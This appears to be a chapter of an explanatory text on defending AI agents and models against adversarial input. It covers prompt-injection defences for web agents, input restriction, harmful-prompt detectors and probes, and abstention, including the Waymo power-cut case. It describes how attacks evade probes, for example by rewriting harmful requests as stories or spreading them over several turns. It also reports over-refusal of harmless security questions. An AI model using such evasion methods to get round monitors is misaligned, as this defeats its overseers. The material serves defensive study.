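An agent that never reads a product review can't follow an instruction planted in it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, use this idea to protect agents that browse the web. Their system works as follows:

1. The site's owner labels the parts of each page that contain reviews, comments or other outside material.
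2. The system hides those parts from the agent and shows a numbered placeholder for each.
3. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate, isolated model and specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no, a date, a number within a range or a choice from a list.
4. A program passes the answer to the agent only if it has the right type.

Even if the adversary controls the isolated model completely, that model can't pass a sentence to the agent. A choice from ten options, the most the system allows, carries 3.3 bits. The agent can ask about each hidden part up to five times, and five such answers carry about 17 bits, roughly as much as one token of text.

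Nikolić and colleagues tested the system with strengthened versions of the attacks from WASP. The attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against the protected one. On 100 tasks without attacks, the protected agents completed about as many as unprotected ones, and the typical cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. A few GitLab tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's email address, and the agent could complete these only if a person approved the text first.

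The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers left one important part of the page unlabelled, 6 percent of attacks succeeded. They also had a language model work out the labels from the structure of the page, without showing it the text. It missed no types of outside content on Reddit, 5.8 percent of them on Booking.com and 8.5 percent on GitLab.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a system in which a language model writes a complete program for the user's task before it receives anything from the website. The model writes the program using a prepared list of operations, such as searching for products or posting a comment. When the program runs on the site, website text can fill in values or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add new operations.

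The table compares Baya with ordinary agents that choose each action after reading the latest page. The costs are for the language models alone.

| System | Tasks completed | Attacks that began to steer the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Ordinary agent, browser and prepared operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
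| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Untrusted Content Masking (GitLab only) | 75.3% | 0% | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

Steering an agent was much easier than completing an attack. No more than 5.6 percent of attacks fully succeeded against any ordinary agent on either site, so the attack figures in the table overstate how often adversaries got what they wanted. The masking system's results aren't directly comparable with the averages above them. Baya completed 92.9 percent of the same GitLab tasks with the same main model.

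Baya's security didn't reduce the number of tasks completed overall, but someone had to build its list of operations by hand for each site and must update it when the site changes. Baya also can't handle a request like "do whatever my boss's email says", because the plan depends on the email. The benchmark included no such requests, so it doesn't measure this limitation. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attackers also did best on these open requests.

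Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that earlier designs with strict separation reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Their agent can ask the user to approve outside material. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This cut approvals by nearly half at most compared with an earlier design, but the user has to notice any malicious instruction in the email.

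*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers some protection without any help from the website. It uses language models to decide which parts of a page a task needs, then hides the rest or stops the agent from clicking on it. Attacks using fake pop-ups succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without this defence and 0.7 percent with it. On ordinary tasks, the completion rate fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, and model costs rose by about half. The system checks only text, so an instruction inside an image could still get through.

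In all these designs, an adversary can still supply a false value of the right type. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". Under Nikolić and colleagues' system, the agent asks an isolated model whether each hidden project name is "dotfiles". An adversary who makes the isolated model answer yes for the wrong project can get the colleague invited there instead. However, the adversary has to guess the user's task in advance and can't choose an unrelated action, such as deleting a project. Fake reviews also remain a problem, since a positive review is a valid input for a shopping agent.

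### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. The term comes from automated driving, where engineers can't control what appears in front of the camera but can limit where and when the car drives itself.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, sets such limits for systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. It allows their use only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was 60 km/h until an amendment raised it to 130 km/h. Within these limits, the manufacturer states the conditions its system can handle, including weather and visibility, and an approval authority assesses the system. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system must prompt the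 driver to take over and must stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

These limits remove many difficult situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked car on a city street. A lower speed also reduces the harm from the errors that remain, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 4.7 times the braking distance of one at 60 km/h.

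These restrictions leave drivers without automation on city streets, on most country roads, or in any weather the manufacturer excludes. The rules also require a driver who can take over, so the system can't give a blind person independent transport, even though people who can't drive might benefit most from automated cars.

An operational design domain describes broad conditions, each of which covers a huge number of possible camera images. If an adversary puts a sticker on a sign beside a permitted motorway on a clear day, the car is still inside its domain.

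### A customer-service model with and without free text

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. At first, customers can type messages of up to 200 tokens, which gives an adversary about 3,100 bits of choice. The shop then replaces the text box with six menu options and a field for an eight-digit order number. The new form allows 600 million combinations, or about 29 bits.

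The options are "Where is my order?", "Cancel my order", "Return an item", "An item is missing", "An item arrived damaged" and "Something else". A program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. It then sends the chosen option and the order record to the model, unless the customer chose "Something else", which connects them to a member of staff.

| Failure | With free text | With the menu and order number |
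|---|---|---|
| A strange message triggers garbled or very long output | Possible | No longer possible from the customer's input |
| A customer gets the model to write a promise that the shop never made | Possible | Much harder, because the customer can't write the words |
| A seller hides an instruction in a product's name | Possible | Still possible if the order record includes the name |
| The model misreads a delivery date in a normal order | Possible | Still possible, but easier to test for |
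| A customer falsely reports damage to get a refund | Possible | Still possible, and takes one click |

Testing becomes much more manageable when only five options can reach the model. If the shop identifies 50 common kinds of order, there are 250 combinations to test, and testers can try each one 100 times in 25,000 runs. They couldn't test free text nearly as thoroughly.

The false damage report shows why a permitted input can still be adversarial. With free text, a dishonest customer might have to persuade the model to pay. With a menu, they can select the request they need, and if the shop pays automatically, causing this particular failure takes no more effort than using the service honestly. The shop could ask for a photograph of the damage, but customers could then submit fake or adversarial images.

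The account check is also essential. If the shop had a million active orders and skipped this check, about one in 100 random eight-digit numbers would match somebody's order. An adversary could then cancel strangers' orders using only valid inputs.

The menu makes it harder for some honest customers to get help. Someone who received a gift may not have the order number. A customer whose problem involves two orders can enter only one, and a customer who doesn't read the menu's language can no longer write in their own. People with limited hand movement may find it easier to dictate a sentence than to work through a menu, and blind customers may be unable to use the menu if its buttons lack screen-reader labels. The menu can help others, including some people with dyslexia who find writing difficult.

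If the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and 15 percent of customers choose "Something else", staff will have to answer 1,500 of them. The shop could send those messages to a language model that can't issue refunds, which would save staff time but bring back most of the risks of free text. For the other five options, the shop might not need a language model, because ordinary software could look up the order and send a prepared reply.

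## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to act

Rules like the shop's menu check only an input's form, so an input can follow every rule and still be unlike anything in the training data. Developers can add a detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input is, and have the system decline to act when the score is too high. Researchers call this abstention, and it includes handing the case to a person or a simpler system. Detectors stop many bad inputs but miss some and flag harmless ones, and declining to act can also cause harm.

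### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detector flags any input for which the model's confidence in its top label is below, say, 60 percent. It misses many unfamiliar inputs, because networks like those Hein and colleagues tested can label random noise with very high confidence.

Another kind measures how far the input is from the training examples inside the model. Let $h$ be the list of numbers a layer produces for the input, and $\mu$ the average of these lists over the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance is

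$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. If one number typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a deviation of 5 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Plain distance would treat them the same. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared the two on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance ranked a toxic text as more unusual than a safe one 73 percent of the time, and Mahalanobis distance did so 94 percent of the time.

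A text detector can also use likelihood, the probability that a language model gives to the text. Gibberish scores very low. But some abnormal texts, such as one word repeated a thousand times, are easy to predict, so they look normal by this measure.

The fourth kind is a classifier trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable inputs. It can learn the signs of known attacks, but it needs examples of them.

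### Trust The Typical, step by step

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, learns only from harmless prompts and treats anything unlike them as suspect. It works as follows:

1. The developers collect about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets.
2. Three existing language models each turn every prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings have nearby vectors.
3. Around each harmless prompt, T3 draws the smallest ball that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours.
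4. For a new prompt, T3 records whether it falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by the other prompts it is checking, and records whether any harmless prompts fall inside, and what share of them.
5. These four measurements from three models make 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted to the same 12 numbers for harmless prompts gives a high score to unusual combinations.
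6. T3 flags the prompt if its score is above a threshold.

Each of the $m$ balls covers about $k/m$ of the harmless prompts, so a new harmless prompt should fall inside about $m \times k/m = k$ balls on average. If $k$ is 5, that is about five balls, while an unfamiliar prompt may fall inside none.

A developer can set the threshold using harmless prompts alone. For example, they could score 10,000 harmless prompts that T3 has not seen and put the threshold just below the 100th-highest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This doesn't determine how many attacks T3 will catch. Ganguly and colleagues instead find the threshold that catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts in each benchmark and report the false-alarm rate there. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a developer would need a sample of future attacks to find that threshold.

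| Harmful prompts | False alarms, T3 | False alarms, best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 73.8% |

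The table shows one of T3's two versions, which did very well on some kinds of abusive text but much worse on most of the harmful requests, probably because a politely worded harmful request looks much like a harmless one. The paper also overstates its best result by calling the OffensEval figure a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative. The improvement is about 26-fold over a commercial service in the paper's own table.

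T3 scored nearly perfectly on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, and almost as well in more than 14 languages, despite learning only from general English prompts. But according to the paper, the harmless prompts in each test came from the same general collection, so T3 could have succeeded by detecting an unusual topic or language rather than harm. The tests don't show how often it would flag a harmless question in Korean. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, T3 wrongly flagged 22 to 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for Llama Guard, a trained classifier.

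T3 also depends on which prompts its developers label harmless. When Ganguly and colleagues used a dataset whose "safe" examples contained a lot of profanity, T3 and every other detector they tested did no better than chance.

### Why detectors have unfamiliar inputs too

Most detectors are learned models, so they too can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained a very small classifier that tracks how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. They measured its F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best version scored 98.4 on one set of disguised harmful requests but only 73.1 and 74.6 on two other benchmarks. A developer who had tested it only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its performance on the other two.

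*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in detectors that Google DeepMind was preparing for use. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model has already computed while processing a prompt, so they need little extra compute. They were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Flagging one percentage point more of ordinary prompts was therefore worthwhile only if it caught at least ten percentage points more of the attacks.

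They chose these thresholds using short prompts, then tested the probes on other kinds of prompts. The last row of the table is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used to judge the prompts instead of a probe.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
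| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed about one in ten short attacks and nearly nine in ten long ones. The long prompts hid a harmful request in a large amount of code. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about one part in 9,000 to a plain average over the tokens.

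A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by chance. That probe flagged 44 percent of ordinary long prompts. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

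Conversations that become harmful over several turns remained difficult even after the other distribution shift was fixed. The probes' training data included such conversations, yet the preferred design still missed about a quarter of the attacks in the test.

An adversary can also search for inputs that look familiar to the detector. Like the input restrictions described earlier, a detector leaves the adversary fewer inputs, but how much this helps depends on the attack. Strings of random-looking tokens stand out, but a request in ordinary words may not. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story, and their preferred probe missed 42 percent of the rewritten attacks. Revising each prompt using feedback was not significantly better than a single rewrite.

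Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must, by definition, depart from natural language, and they have some evidence for this. One attack method turns harmful instructions into a student's innocent-sounding questions, and T3 caught 95 percent of these with a false-alarm rate of only 4.4 percent. But that method was built to fool language models, not to evade T3. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that copy legitimate inputs exactly, such as the false damage report or a malicious entry on a to-do list.

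### Most alarms are false when bad inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are pathological. A detector catches 95 percent of these and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 95 pathological inputs and 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

More than 99 percent of the detector's alarms are false, even though it sounds accurate. For half of them to be correct, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500. T3's lowest false-alarm rate in the table above, 2 percent, would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

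The alarms are still informative. About one in 106 flagged inputs is pathological, compared with one in 10,000 of all inputs, so it is worth running a slower, better check on the flagged ones. If that check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 90 pathological inputs and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half the remaining alarms are correct. In practice, harmless inputs that confuse one detector are more likely to confuse another, so the improvement would be smaller.

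Kramár and colleagues combined checks in a similar way. They used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the estimates were quite uncertain.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an unfamiliar input is to refuse it. In a 2025 evaluation cited in *Exstill* (2026), the classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen messages to and from its Claude models cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million queries, and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

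Refusals and extra computation have since fallen a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system in which a probe that needs little computation checks everything, and a stronger group of classifiers runs only when needed. Over a month in use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Anthropic measured its extra computation at about 1 percent on traffic to another model. The refusal figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, which counts the rise in all refusals, including refusals of harmful queries.

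Averages like these also don't show who gets refused. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security. A teacher who explains past cyberattacks would therefore be flagged about ten times as often as most users. OpenAI also warns that its monitors may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them.

Asking the user to confirm or rephrase inconveniences honest users less than refusing does, and it suits typing errors and unfinished messages. It does little against an adversary, who can just confirm.

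A human reviewer can correct false alarms, but reviewing takes time. At two minutes each, the 10,094 alarms in the example would take 336 hours. Automatic checks are much faster. T3 took 60 to 155 milliseconds to check finished answers, and checking every 20 tokens as a model wrote added 1.5 to 6 percent to the running time. Slower checks can run alongside the model so that the user doesn't have to wait, but the user may then see a harmful answer before the check finishes. According to *Exstill*, one of OpenAI's checks sometimes runs this way.

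A system can also switch to a simpler or less capable backup. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. When an input is faulty, a backup helps only if the same fault doesn't affect it.

Machines that move need a safe stop, a state in which doing nothing is harmless. Freezing in place is often enough for a factory robot, but not for a car in the middle of an intersection.

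### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car would request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before going. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road.

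The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours they had little trouble. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 pm and that answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at the dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they appear to have counted stops as cars. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

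In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency says it found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

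The power cut would have caused serious disruption even without driverless cars. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent, and most were unrelated to Waymo. But SFMTA believes its count is too low, because staff were busy responding to the emergency. The ambulance's delay is hard to attribute to anything except the stopped car.

Each request for help may have been sensible on its own, but hundreds of cars met the same unfamiliar condition at once. In a hypothetical example, ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the next car to ask for help waits seven and a half minutes. Waymo did have few remote workers for its fleet. By March 2026 it employed 70 for about 3,000 cars across the country, according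 to KQED.

Declining to act also did more harm as more cars did it. Suppose a car has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake if it proceeds, and a mistake would be 500 times as harmful as a short wait on an empty street. If the harm of that wait is 1, the expected harm of proceeding is 5, so the car should wait. If the street is already jammed and an ambulance is behind the car, the harm of waiting might be 20, and the car should go. A threshold that doesn't depend on what the other cars are doing can't account for this.

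Stopping the whole service didn't fix the problem quickly either. SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its rides. Waymo said its crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for a safe stop. Without one, a company might count a car that pauses in a traffic lane as safely stopped.

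Waymo has since given its cars a way to detect that an area has lost power, so they request help less often, and it has set up alerts for sudden rises in requests. Less caution also has risks. California later barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nothing suggests that the changes for power cuts caused these incidents, in which the cars made the opposite error and kept going when they should have stopped.

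### When an adversary wants the system to stop

An adversary could exploit a cautious response like that of Waymo's cars, though nobody attacked them that day. Suppose a sticker makes a car misread a road sign 20 percent of the time. The developer adds a detector that stops the car whenever it flags a sign. It flags 90 percent of signs with stickers, including 90 percent of those the car would misread. Misreadings fall from 20 to 2 percent, but the car now either stops or misreads the sign 92 percent of the time, so an adversary who only wants to disrupt traffic succeeds far more often than before.

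Abstention makes most chosen errors harder to cause, but it makes one chosen outcome, a loss of service, easier. An adversary may need a careful search to make a self-driving car read "stop" as one particular other sign. To make the car decline, the adversary needs only an input that looks strange enough, and knows in advance what the car will do.

An adversary could also overload the people who review the alarms. In the base-rate example, 10,000 strange but harmless messages would roughly double their work. Reviewers would then take longer to get to real attacks and to honest users whom the detector had flagged by mistake.

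Developers can limit the damage by restricting a response to the user who triggered it. OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to some of its models when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a company that builds on these models doesn't tell OpenAI which of its users sent each request, the whole company can lose access, so one malicious user could shut out all the others. If the company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the malicious user.
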